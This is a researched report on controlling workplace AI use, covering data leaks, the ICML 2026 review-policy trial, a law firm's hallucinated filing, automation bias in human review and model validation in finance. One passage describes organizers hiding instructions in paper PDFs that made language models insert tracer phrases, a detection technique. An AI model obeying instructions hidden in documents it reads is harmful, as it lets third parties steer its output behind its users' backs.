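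No independent trial appears to have measured how much warnings, blocking or training reduce leaks of company data into AI tools. Security vendors publish counts of sensitive pastes among their customers, but these include only pastes the software recognizes at companies that chose to buy it, and high counts help vendors sell the product. The number of blocked pastes also overstates how many leaks were prevented, since some were false alarms and some employees shared the data another way. A company could test warnings on randomly chosen teams, but it would need a second way to find leaks, such as an anonymous survey, because the software misses some.

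### What employees report under bans and policies

The best available figures on sensitive material entering AI tools are self-reported by employees. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) is based on a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries. The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). Its workplace findings come from a smaller group of more than 32,000 workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*).

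In an anonymous survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 48% of employees who used AI at work said they had put company information, such as financial, sales or customer data, into a public AI tool, and 34% said they had done so at least "sometimes". These figures don't measure how many uploads there were, how sensitive the material was or whether any harm followed. Even with anonymity, the University of Melbourne and KPMG warn, people may have underreported their misuse.

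Many employees did not know the rules or did not use the tools their employer provided. More than half (56%) said they had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to. For work, 70% said they used free public AI tools and 42% tools from their employer, with some using both.

The survey also found more misuse where employers had rules. Uploading sensitive material and similar breaches were most common among employees who said their employer had banned generative AI (67%) or had a policy on its use (56%), compared with 33% among those with no policy and 38% among those who were unsure. The University of Melbourne and KPMG conclude that outright bans may be ineffective.

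The data do not support so strong a conclusion. A single survey cannot show whether the rule or the misuse came first, and a company may ban AI because its staff have already leaked something. Banks and hospitals also have more confidential data to leak and more reason to ban AI. Employees without a policy cannot report breaking one, and those with a policy may be better at recognizing that what they uploaded was sensitive. Only 6% of employees reported a ban, so the 67% comes from a fairly small group. The figures do show that many people knowingly break rules on AI, but not how many would have uploaded data if there had been no rules.

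### A randomized trial of two rules

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* by assigning rules at random. They worked with the organizers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) 2026, where 17,886 reviewers assessed 24,661 papers. Reviewers read unpublished work and advise on which papers to accept, so the organizers, like many employers, had to protect both confidentiality and human judgment.

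The conference had two policies. The conservative policy banned language models at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use in tools such as search engines and spell checkers. Under the permissive policy, reviewers could use a model to understand a paper and related research, and to polish their own writing. They could give the paper only to a tool that did not train on its inputs and kept them for a limited time. They could not ask a model to judge the paper, identify its strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or write the review.

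Authors could insist on the ban, and they did so for 29.4% of main-track papers. Half the reviewers said they would accept either policy. The researchers randomized papers and reviewers separately within these limits. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed either policy, they moved a random 10% (1,686) to the ban. Of the reviewers who accepted either policy and whose assigned papers all permitted limited use, they randomly assigned 1,008 to the ban and 912 to limited use. They then compared what the two groups wrote about the same 940 papers.

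The table shows the results of the first comparison. Senior reviewers, called area chairs, rated the quality of the reviews, and the researchers adjusted the ratings for how strict each chair was.

| Outcome | Ban | Limited use |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average paper score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |
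| Rated review quality (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The policy made almost no difference to decisions, scores or confidence. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly better, perhaps partly because of their length. The comparison of reviewers also found that reviews were longer under limited use, by 199 characters, but it found no difference in quality.

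The evidence suggests that these small effects were not due to reviewers ignoring the rules. The researchers ran 500 reviews from each randomized group through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It classified 48.2% of the reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under limited use. Allowing for sampling error, the ban raised the share by roughly 7 to 19 percentage points.

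Detectors make mistakes, so this one cannot be used to determine how many people broke the ban. But if it made the same kinds of mistakes in both groups, they would not explain the gap. The detector also checks only the final text, so it would miss a reviewer who gave a confidential paper to a chatbot and then wrote the review themselves. For a company worried about leaks, that may be a more serious breach than using a chatbot to write the review.

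To enforce the ban, the organizers hid text in the PDF of each paper it covered, instructing any language model that read the file to include two particular phrases in its answer. They chose the phrases at random from about 170,000, then searched the reviews for them and checked each match by hand. They estimated the chance of even one false accusation among roughly 53,000 reviews at about 1 in 10,000. This method flagged around 1.5% of those reviews. The organizers found that 398 reviewers who were also authors had broken the ban, and they rejected 497 of those reviewers' papers.

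The trap's flags were very accurate, but it missed most violations. It worked only if a reviewer uploaded the file, the model followed the hidden instruction, and the reviewer left both phrases in the text. It also flagged 2.9% of reviews under the permissive policy, where the organizers took no action. The rate was lower under the ban, so the ban may have had some effect, but that comparison covers all reviewers, many of whom had chosen their policy.

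An anonymous survey in July 2026 gave a much higher figure for violations. It drew 1,486 responses, including 1,311 from reviewers, or about 7% of all reviewers. Of the 732 who said they were under the ban, 165 (22.5%) admitted using a language model. Of the 425 who said they were under the permissive policy, 155 (36.5%) admitted at least one forbidden use. The most common was brainstorming feedback or questions (24.2%), followed by drafting an outline or part of the review (16.2%).

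These percentages do not show that the ban worked better, because any use violated the ban while only certain uses violated the permissive policy, and many respondents had chosen their policy. The true rates could also differ from the survey's, since the organizers excluded people they had already caught, and reviewers with the conference's top award made up 41% of respondents but 25% of all reviewers. Reweighting for awards barely changed the results (23.3% and 35.9%), but it could not correct for violators who declined to answer or lied.

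Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or doubtful use often blamed their workload, time pressure and uncertainty about what was allowed. Under the permissive policy, 40.7% had used a model to check a paper's technical correctness, which the rules did not mention. But 61.7% of the nonusers who gave a reason cited the policy, so the rules apparently restrained many people.

Violation rates at a company would probably differ. Conference reviewers work without pay or a line manager, usually on computers that the organizers do not control, while an employer can monitor accounts, block uploads and dismiss staff. Reviewers at a machine learning conference also know these tools unusually well. Every reviewer in the trial had some rule to follow, so Kim and colleagues could not compare having a policy with having none.

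The trial also did not measure the outcomes that matter most to a company, such as leaks and factual errors, so the near-zero effect on decisions does not mean that a ban would leave a company's incidents unchanged. The finding most likely to apply to companies is that a rule can change behavior even if some people break it. An employer that permits some uses of a chatbot and forbids others will probably have similar trouble telling from the finished text whether staff followed the rule.

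Some reviewers suggested that the conference provide its own approved model and log its use. This would make compliance easier to see, but only for people who used that model. Kim and colleagues cite another study in which workers preferred a commercial AI tool to the internal ones their employer had approved.

### Why staff may not disclose AI use

Rules requiring staff to disclose their use of AI are meant to help managers identify work that needs closer checking. In the Melbourne survey, however, 57% of employees said they had avoided revealing that they had used AI or had presented its output as their own.

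The researchers hired two master's students with consulting experience to write research briefs for four fictitious clients. The students first wrote each brief without AI and then revised it with ChatGPT 3.5. At a training session, managers from a large consulting firm were randomly assigned to one of two classrooms, and only those in one room were told which version of each brief involved ChatGPT. Of about 130 managers, 92 completed the task, 43 with disclosure and 49 without.

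Without disclosure, the managers could not tell which briefs had used ChatGPT. They thought it had contributed to 78% of the briefs that used it and 73% of those that did not, a difference that chance could easily explain. With disclosure, the figures were 84% and 44%. Disclosure therefore helped managers tell the briefs apart, although many still suspected AI after learning that the analysts had not used it.

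Disclosure also put the analysts at a disadvantage. Managers who did not know the source rated the ChatGPT version about 0.4 points higher than the original on a seven-point scale and thought the two had taken about as long to write. Managers who knew the source estimated that the ChatGPT version had taken roughly a quarter less time, although it had taken longer because the students wrote the original brief first and then revised it. These managers rated the ChatGPT version only about 0.2 points higher, but the sample was too small to establish that disclosure caused the smaller gap.

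An analyst who expects to lose credit for disclosing AI use has a reason to stay silent, especially if managers cannot detect it themselves. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend combining a duty to disclose with monitoring, shared responsibility for risks, and rewards that recognize the work people do with AI. They did not test this combination, and their experiment did not measure whether employees obey a disclosure rule or whether managers who know about AI use find more errors. The experiment involved one firm and an old model. The managers had also never met the analysts, and managers who know and trust their staff might react differently.

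### The Sullivan & Cromwell filing

On April 9, 2026, the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a court document containing AI hallucinations, even though it had a detailed policy and compulsory training. The document was an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. A week later Andrew Dietderich, a partner at the firm, learned that the motion contained false citations and other errors. The firm's April 18 letter to the judge (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026) describes in unusual detail the controls that should have prevented this.

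Lawyers at the firm had to complete two training modules before they could use its generative AI tools, and the firm tracked and verified completion. The training covered invented cases and inaccurate quotations, and included the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything." Failing to check AI output independently breached firm policy. The office manual also required lawyers to check every answer and citation. The firm had a separate procedure for reviewing legal citations, whether or not a lawyer had used AI.

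According to the letter, whoever prepared the motion did not follow the AI policy, and the citation review then missed the false citations. It also missed other errors that the firm attributed wholly or partly to people. Boies Schiller Flexner, the opposing law firm, found and reported the problems. Sullivan & Cromwell then reviewed all its filings in the case and listed 42 corrections, half of them to the motion. The corrections included fixing wrong volume and page numbers and replacing quotations. The firm said the errors in its other filings did not come from AI.

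The filing was an incident rather than a near miss because the false material reached the court. The damage to the client's case seems to have been limited. The judge allowed the liquidators to start gathering information in the United States on April 22 (Law360, *Prince Global Holdings Limited*, 2026).

The case shows that a serious failure can happen despite tracked training and a strict written rule, even at a firm with more than 900 lawyers and a reputation for careful work. Trained staff may still not check citations late at night before an emergency filing, and haste or misplaced trust may also have weakened the citation review.

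The reason the controls failed is less clear. The letter did not explain why the lawyers broke the policy or, as Insurance Journal (2026) noted, identify the AI program. If someone used an outside chatbot, the training requirement may never have applied to them, because it controlled access only to the firm's own tools. In that case the firm would need tighter control over tools. If they used an approved tool, they had presumably completed the training and still did not check the output, so the firm would need a better check before filing.

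One case also cannot show whether the training reduced errors, because nobody outside the firm knows how many documents its lawyers prepared with AI or how many hallucinations they caught before filing. A firm that caught 99 bad filings and missed one would look the same in the news as a firm that caught none.

Public cases also include only errors that someone noticed. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes several cases in which opposing lawyers found false citations and some in which they did not. In Dec v. Mullin, a federal appeals court criticized the opposing side for failing to notice citations to nonexistent cases and an invented quotation. Presumably some errors also get past the judge and never become public.

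*Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (Mukunda, 2026) cites a database of similar incidents that grew from about 90 entries to 1,333 in a year. Lawyers used AI more during that time, and their opponents had more reason to look for its mistakes, so the increase does not show that firms' policies became less effective. Many entries also involve small firms or people representing themselves, who may have had no policy.

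A rule to verify everything is hard to enforce because a skipped check leaves no trace until someone finds an error. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026) recommends that a junior lawyer print the cited cases and compare them with the draft, and that a more senior colleague then repeat the work. A firm could go further and refuse to file a document until both lawyers had attached their marked copies. The lawyers could still read carelessly, but a supervisor would see when a copy was missing.

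## Human review of AI output

Human review is one of the most common controls on AI output. For example, a lawyer may compare every cited case with the original. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organizations with AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. But EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that adding a person does not by itself produce better outcomes. In experiments, reviewers have caught from about 20% to about 80% of errors, depending on the task and how the review worked.

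### How a review works

Suppose an insurer uses a language model to draft 600 letters a day telling customers whether it will pay their claims. The insurer first decides whether a person will review all the letters, a random sample, those about large claims, or those the system marks as doubtful. HIIG, a German research institute, argues from a case study of lending that human judgment matters most in ambiguous cases, which is a reason to review the letters marked as doubtful.

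The insurer also decides what the reviewer sees. A reviewer who sees only the finished letter can correct its tone, but needs the policy and the claim file to check whether the customer is covered for flood damage. The insurer can also show the reviewer the AI's reasons or a confidence score, and can show the AI's answer before or after the reviewer has formed an opinion.

Reviewers have limited time to use this information. Two reviewers who each work seven hours have 84 seconds for each of the 600 letters. If reading a claim file takes eight minutes, they can properly check only 105 letters, although the insurer could still report that a person had reviewed all 600.

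Reviewers also need the authority to reject a letter, and rejecting it should not be much harder than approving it. If approval takes one click and rejection takes a written explanation and a call to a manager, a reviewer with a long queue has a good reason to approve.

Finally, the system records the AI's draft, the reviewer's decision and changes, and the time spent reviewing. A 99% approval rate could mean that the letters are excellent or that reviewers aren't reading them. To find out which, the insurer can have a second person thoroughly recheck some of the approved letters.

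The table shows four common kinds of review.

| Kind of review | What the reviewer does | What it can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redoing the work | Decides the claim from the file, then compares the result with the letter | Most kinds of error, including omissions | Uses up much of the time the AI saves |
| Checking a sample | Thoroughly checks a random 5% of letters | About 5% of errors at most, before the letters go out | Leaves the other letters unchecked |
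| Checking low-confidence items | Checks only letters the system marks as doubtful | Errors on which the system's confidence was low | Misses errors made with high confidence |
| Simple approval | Reads the letter and clicks "approve" | Obvious errors | Can look like a thorough check in the records |

Sampling is mainly useful for measuring errors. If a careful checker finds none in 300 randomly chosen letters, the insurer can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. This limit is approximately three divided by the number of letters checked. The calculation assumes the checker would notice every error, so it does not work for a sample that someone approved without checking carefully.

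### Biased advice on hiring and lending

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany would correct a discriminatory AI. The AI was a recommendation system that graded applicants, so the experiment shows how people respond to advice but not how well they spot errors in generated text.

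The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. These people added up sets of numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. The researchers therefore knew who would have been a good employee or borrower. They used the results to train "fair" models, whose inputs were age, education, income and an interview score, and "generic" models, whose inputs also included gender and nationality. The generic models strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

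Of the professionals, 460 made their choices without AI, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. Each chose between two applicants 12 times and earned money based on the performance of one of the applicants they chose. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

This warning had no visible effect. Even when the AI's recommendation was strongest, the professionals chose the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. They did not follow either model much, and they followed the discriminatory one as readily as the fair one. How much they said they had relied on the AI did not match their choices.

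The advice still changed whom professionals chose. Without AI, they tended to favor women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared. The generic model shifted choices toward men and against Italians, and male professionals who used it favored men, while those without AI favored women.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, describes the professionals' behavior as aversion to algorithms rather than excessive trust in them. This aversion lowered their earnings. Bankers with the generic model earned an average of 110 points but would have earned 120 by always following it. These figures may overstate the gap, because the researchers had no separate data on which to test their models.

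The professionals rejected about 45% of the strongest recommendations, but they rejected good and bad advice about equally often. A reviewer has to reject bad advice more often than good to catch errors, so the 45% rejection rate does not mean that they caught 45% of the discrimination.

People followed biased advice much more closely in an experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 528 people in the United States online and asked them to choose applicants for 16 kinds of jobs. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and select three people to interview. Two applicants were white men and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men, all four equally qualified. The fifth lacked the qualifications, and the researchers excluded rounds in which a participant chose him.

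The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so that they could control the bias. For "moderate" bias, they used the rates at which three real language models had favored white applicants, and they also reversed those rates. For "severe" bias, the AI recommended applicants of only one group. The table shows the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

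| AI advice | AI recommendations favoring white applicants | Estimated chance that a participant favored white applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias for white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the AI's bias the participants removed. When the AI was severely biased toward white applicants, its rate was 51 percentage points above the participants' own rate of 49%, and the participants ended up 41 points above it. They therefore removed about a fifth of the bias. They also removed about a fifth when the AI was severely biased against white applicants, and between a quarter and a third for low-status jobs. For high-status jobs, they removed essentially none of the moderate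 bias. This result is more worrying because moderate bias was closest to how real models behaved.

The participants were not professional recruiters and lost nothing by following the AI. When applicants were equally qualified, using its advice to break a tie was also reasonable. No single shortlist was clearly wrong, and the discrimination was visible only across many shortlists. A recruiter who sees one vacancy at a time could therefore easily miss it, so an employer would also have to examine the overall pattern of decisions.

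The two experiments probably produced such different results because the JRC's professionals could see real differences between applicants and had money at stake. Neither experiment supports the assumption that a person who makes the final decision will correct a biased system.

### How often people catch wrong answers

Errors in figures and facts are easier to count. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people a task similar to ordinary office work. Each person looked at ten tables from company reports and judged whether a greenhouse gas emissions figure, supposedly extracted by AI, was correct. The researchers wrote the wrong figures themselves, modeling them on mistakes that language models had made in an earlier project.

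People caught 82% of simple slips, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of errors in which the AI had supposedly taken a figure from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. They also rejected some correct figures. Only 21% accepted one that required knowledge of two ways of counting emissions from electricity.

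These catch rates can go into the formula for remaining errors. In the earlier hypothetical example, a company had 200 errors in 10,000 outputs and reviewed 80% of its outputs. If all the errors were simple slips, a catch rate of 82% would leave 69. If they all required knowledge of the rules, a catch rate of 31% would leave 150. Reviewing every output would reduce the 150 only to 138, so a company with this problem would do better to find reviewers who know the rules.

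People did worse with a working chatbot. *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes experiments in which participants solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, with a short explanation for each answer. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports nearly 10,000 individual trials across three such experiments.

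Participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time, so they caught about 20% of them. They rejected 7.3% of its correct answers. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer wrongly. Access raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half the chatbot's answers were wrong.

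Professional reviewers might do better than these participants, who had asked for help with a puzzle, because reviewers know that their job is to find mistakes. The chatbot's wrong answers were also the ones people often reach by themselves, so some participants who appeared to follow it would have made the same mistake without it.

Experience reduces the harm from wrong AI advice but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When the suggestion was right, they rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

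### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result from it: following bad advice and overlooking problems that the machine did not mention. The missing contract clause in COSO's example is an error of the second kind.

People who trust AI more tend to catch fewer of its errors. Shaw and Nave found that they were more likely to follow wrong answers, and Beck and colleagues found that people with a favorable view of AI missed more errors. People may also trust generative AI more than they should because it writes well. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, all of which a language model can supply even when its answer is wrong.

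Evidence on the effect of workload is mixed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes older research on aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they are under heavy mental load. But in Shaw and Nave's experiment, people given 30 seconds per puzzle followed 72% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 75% among people without a limit, although time pressure made them worse at the puzzles overall. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology experts and a conventional AI tool, found that time pressure did not make the experts drop correct judgments more often, but their estimates were further off when they did. A longer deadline may therefore improve reviewers' own reasoning without making them much more skeptical of the AI.

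People who search for something tend to miss it more often when it is rare, which *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calls the low-prevalence effect. The experiments above could not test this because errors were common in them. Four of the seven figures that Beck and colleagues scored were wrong, as were about half the chatbot's answers and 12 of the last 40 suggestions shown to the radiologists. A reviewer in an office where 2% of outputs are wrong could well catch a smaller share of the errors than these participants did.

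Reviewers may check less simply because they expect few errors. *Counting the Bandages* simulated reviews with language models, telling one reviewer the true error rate of 30% and another a false rate of 3%. The reviewer given the true rate looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. The reviewer given the false rate looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. Human reviewers may behave differently, but they too have less reason to check a tool they believe is nearly perfect.

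Reviewers also miss errors that match their own beliefs. In the JRC experiment, the model that favored men influenced male professionals more than female ones, and the fair model did not remove German professionals' bias against Italian applicants.

### Changes that improve review

The largest measured improvement with generative AI came from combining rewards with feedback. In another experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed the chatbot's correct answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling good answers from bad ones.

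The experiment does not show whether the money or the feedback made the difference. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a chance of a bonus without feedback, and the offer had no meaningful effect. This suggests that feedback matters more, though the bonus was only £0.75 and went to just the most accurate 10%.

Immediate feedback is hard to give at work because nobody knows yet which outputs are wrong. A company could plant known errors in the reviewers' queue, then tell the reviewers which ones they missed and remove those errors. This would also let the company estimate what share of errors reviewers catch. *Counting the Bandages* cites research suggesting that planted errors can make detection look better than it is, so the planted errors should resemble the tool's real mistakes as closely as possible.

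Another approach is to make reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces excessive reliance on AI, but some over-reliance remains. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimates first, yet wrong advice still led them to abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 cases (about 7%). Good advice led them to correct a mistaken judgment in only 29 cases. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, readers of X-ray images also judged before they saw the output of a conventional AI system. Their accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points when the AI was wrong (9.6 among students) and rose by 13.4 points when it was right.

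For generative AI, there is less evidence that reviewers should decide before they see the AI's answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues (2026) in which AI gave doctors either a first or a second opinion. Doctors made better diagnoses under both arrangements than with conventional resources, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Deciding first also takes nearly as long as redoing the work, so a company would probably reserve it for important cases.

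Explanations from the AI are a less reliable remedy. *AI Consilium* cites a randomized study in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate even when the system explained them visually. *Trusting the Tool* summarizes research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easier to check than to work out, and can otherwise increase it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer more as checking becomes harder. A link to the relevant policy clause would therefore probably help the insurer more than a paragraph on why the AI rejected the claim.

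Reviewers' decisions also depend on how much work a rejection creates. Beck and colleagues required half their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These participants missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. A company that worries mainly about missed errors should let reviewers flag a problem and leave the correction to someone else.

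The evidence for training is weaker. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take a test of unconscious associations between race and status before choosing applicants. This appeared to shift choices away from stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists helping people form accurate expectations of a system only as a potential remedy. A company could do this cheaply by telling reviewers the tool's measured error rate for each kind of document.

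### Whether poor design explains the results

Many of these experiments arguably tested human review done badly. The participants were often new to the task, earned a flat fee and had little to lose from a mistake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports this view. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Other studies of experts on realistic tasks did find the bias, but their evidence for it was much weaker. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the advice properly.

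The improvement from rewards and feedback fits this explanation, as does the JRC's finding that professionals did not defer to the AI. But those professionals still let discrimination through, and expert radiologists followed many wrong suggestions. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which doctors showed significant automation bias when a language model gave them wrong advice. Better incentives and more expertise seem to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

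Human reviewers also missed errors before generative AI. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted in a paper. A company whose reviewers catch 30% of AI errors should therefore check what share of human errors they caught before it concludes that AI has made review worse.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the JRC researchers' summary of their study, recommends clear guidance on when to override the AI, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and data for reviewers on their own performance. It does not recommend abandoning human review. The professionals had asked for better guidance and feedback. But the experiment did not test any of these measures, and none of the experiments described here counted incidents at a company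 before and after it changed its reviews.

The insurer in the earlier example still has to decide how to use its reviewers' 14 hours a day. Suppose 12 of its 600 daily letters (2%) contain an error. If the reviewers simply approve every letter and catch 20% of the errors, they stop between two and three. If they instead check letters thoroughly, they might catch 80% of the errors in those letters but have time for only 105. A random 105 would contain about two errors, and the reviewers would stop fewer than two. If the insurer can pick out risky letters well enough that the 105 contain 60% of all errors, they would stop almost six. With these catch rates, thorough checking stops more errors whenever the selected letters contain more than a quarter of the total. The insurer can estimate that share by also thoroughly checking a random sample of the remaining letters.

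## Validation and audit evidence in finance and accounting

Validation tests the tool itself, whereas a human reviewer checks its outputs one at a time. Companies usually validate a tool before anyone acts on its outputs, so that they know how often the tool is wrong and on what kinds of work. Banks have long validated statistical models, such as those that estimate how likely a borrower is to default, and their routine is the obvious starting point for validating generative AI in finance.

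### How a bank validates a model

Three US bank regulators revised their joint advice on managing model risk on April 17, 2026. In the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a bank first lists the models it uses or is developing, then ranks them by how much a mistake would matter. The ranking depends on exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio the model affects, and on the model's purpose. A model that helps the bank meet a legal requirement ranks above one that forecasts how many people will visit a branch.

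People independent of the developers then test the model. They need enough expertise to find its faults and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. They examine the model's assumptions and data, and they compare its outputs with what happened. If the model estimated that 3% of a group of borrowers would default within a year and 5% did, they look for the reason and may have the model rebuilt.

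A bank generally validates a model before first using it. If the business need is urgent, it may use the model before validation, but it should tell users about the model's limits and restrict or closely monitor its use. The bank continues monitoring the model after launch because customers, products and markets change. It also keeps records of the model and any exceptions it allowed. Internal auditors check whether staff follow the process, without repeating the validation.

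A vendor's model is harder to examine because the vendor may keep its code, data and methods secret. The bank can still test the model's output, and regulators expect it to, but free text is harder to test. A bank can check a default forecast against later defaults, but if a summary of a loan file leaves out an important fact, later events may never reveal the omission.

The validators therefore have to create their own standard. They could take 300 past loan files, ask two experienced loan officers to list the facts that each summary must contain, and score the tool's summaries against the lists. Since the same request can produce different answers, they should run each file several times. They should also keep the files and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model.

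COSO suggests a scoring guide for each use, covering, for example, accuracy, completeness and tone. It also expects companies to replace a single pass mark with separate limits on, for example, errors, data leaks and bias. This approach suits free text, but the company sets the limits, and a poor tool will pass if they are too loose.

### When managers rely on AI

A public company's managers need evidence that their controls over financial reporting work. Under the working definition in COSO's guidance, AI output becomes part of that evidence when managers depend on it to support the design or operation of such a control.

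To show when a company is relying on AI, COSO describes a tool that matches journal entries, the individual records in a company's books, to supporting documents. If a manager approves a posting using only the AI's output, the company is relying on the AI. If the AI only suggests matches, and the person responsible for the control redoes all the matches or a sample of them and documents the review, the company is not relying on it.

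When a company relies on generative AI in a control over financial reporting, it must meet the same standard of evidence as for its other controls. It has to document the prompt, the settings and the model version, explain how it chose its samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to show that the control worked. If it doesn't rely on the AI in this way, it may need less evidence. For uses with a significant impact, COSO also recommends logs detailed enough for an investigation, including prompts, outputs and any plugins.

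The saved output may be the only evidence of what the manager saw, because a language model may answer the same prompt differently and the vendor may have withdrawn the model by the time of the audit.

COSO's treatment of samples seems too generous. Suppose the tool matches 10,000 entries, and an accountant redoes 60 of them and finds no errors. She can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 5% of the matches are wrong, so there could be almost 500 errors. The company still relies on the AI, in any ordinary sense, for the other 9,940 matches. An auditor could reasonably ask for the stronger evidence, or at least a much larger sample.

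### Setting a threshold for automatic posting

Another of COSO's examples is a generative AI agent for reconciliation (checking that two sets of records agree). The agent posts a match automatically only if its confidence exceeds a validated threshold and the match breaks no policy. It sends everything else to a queue for human review, with enough context for the reviewer to decide.

COSO gives no figures, so the table uses invented ones. The agent proposes 10,000 matches a month, of which 230 are wrong. Reviewers spend three minutes on each match in the queue and catch 80% of the wrong ones.

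| Confidence threshold | Posted automatically | Wrong automatic postings | Sent to reviewers | Review hours | Total wrong postings after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6,000 | 6 | 4,000 | 200 | 51 |
| 95% | 8,000 | 20 | 2,000 | 100 | 62 |
| 90% | 9,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 50 | 86 |
| 80% | 9,600 | 110 | 400 | 20 | 134 |

Lowering the threshold from 99% to 95% saves 100 hours and adds 11 wrong postings. Lowering it again to 90% saves only 50 hours and adds 24. To decide where to stop, the company can look at the matches that each change would release from review. Let *p* be the share of those matches that are wrong, *d* the reviewers' catch rate, *L* the cost of a wrong posting and *r* the cost of reviewing one match. Automatic posting is cheaper when

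*p·d·L* < *r*.

If a reviewer costs $50 an hour, each review costs $2.50. If a wrong posting costs $200 to correct, automatic posting is cheaper when fewer than about 1.6% of the matches are wrong. In the example, 0.7% of the matches with confidence between 95% and 99% are wrong, so the company should post them automatically. It should review those with confidence between 90% and 95%, because 3% of them are wrong. An average cost is misleading if a few errors could be enormous, so the company should also send every large payment to a reviewer, whatever the agent's confidence.

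A stricter threshold can increase the number of wrong postings. Suppose the company has only 100 review hours and sets the threshold at 99%. Reviewers then have 90 seconds for each match instead of three minutes. If their catch rate falls to 60%, about 96 wrong postings remain, compared with 62 at the 95% threshold. COSO's appendix describes a milder version of this problem at a shared services center, where a wrong currency setting sent many matches to the exception queue and delayed the month-end close by two days.

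The calculation also depends on how reliable the confidence scores are. A company can't assume that 95% of the matches scored at 95% are correct without checking. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, cites research that distinguishes producing a confidence score from producing one that helps predict errors. Even scores that rank matches well may offer few usable thresholds. For example, if the agent gives 9,000 of its 10,000 matches the same score, no threshold can send only half of those 9,000 to review.

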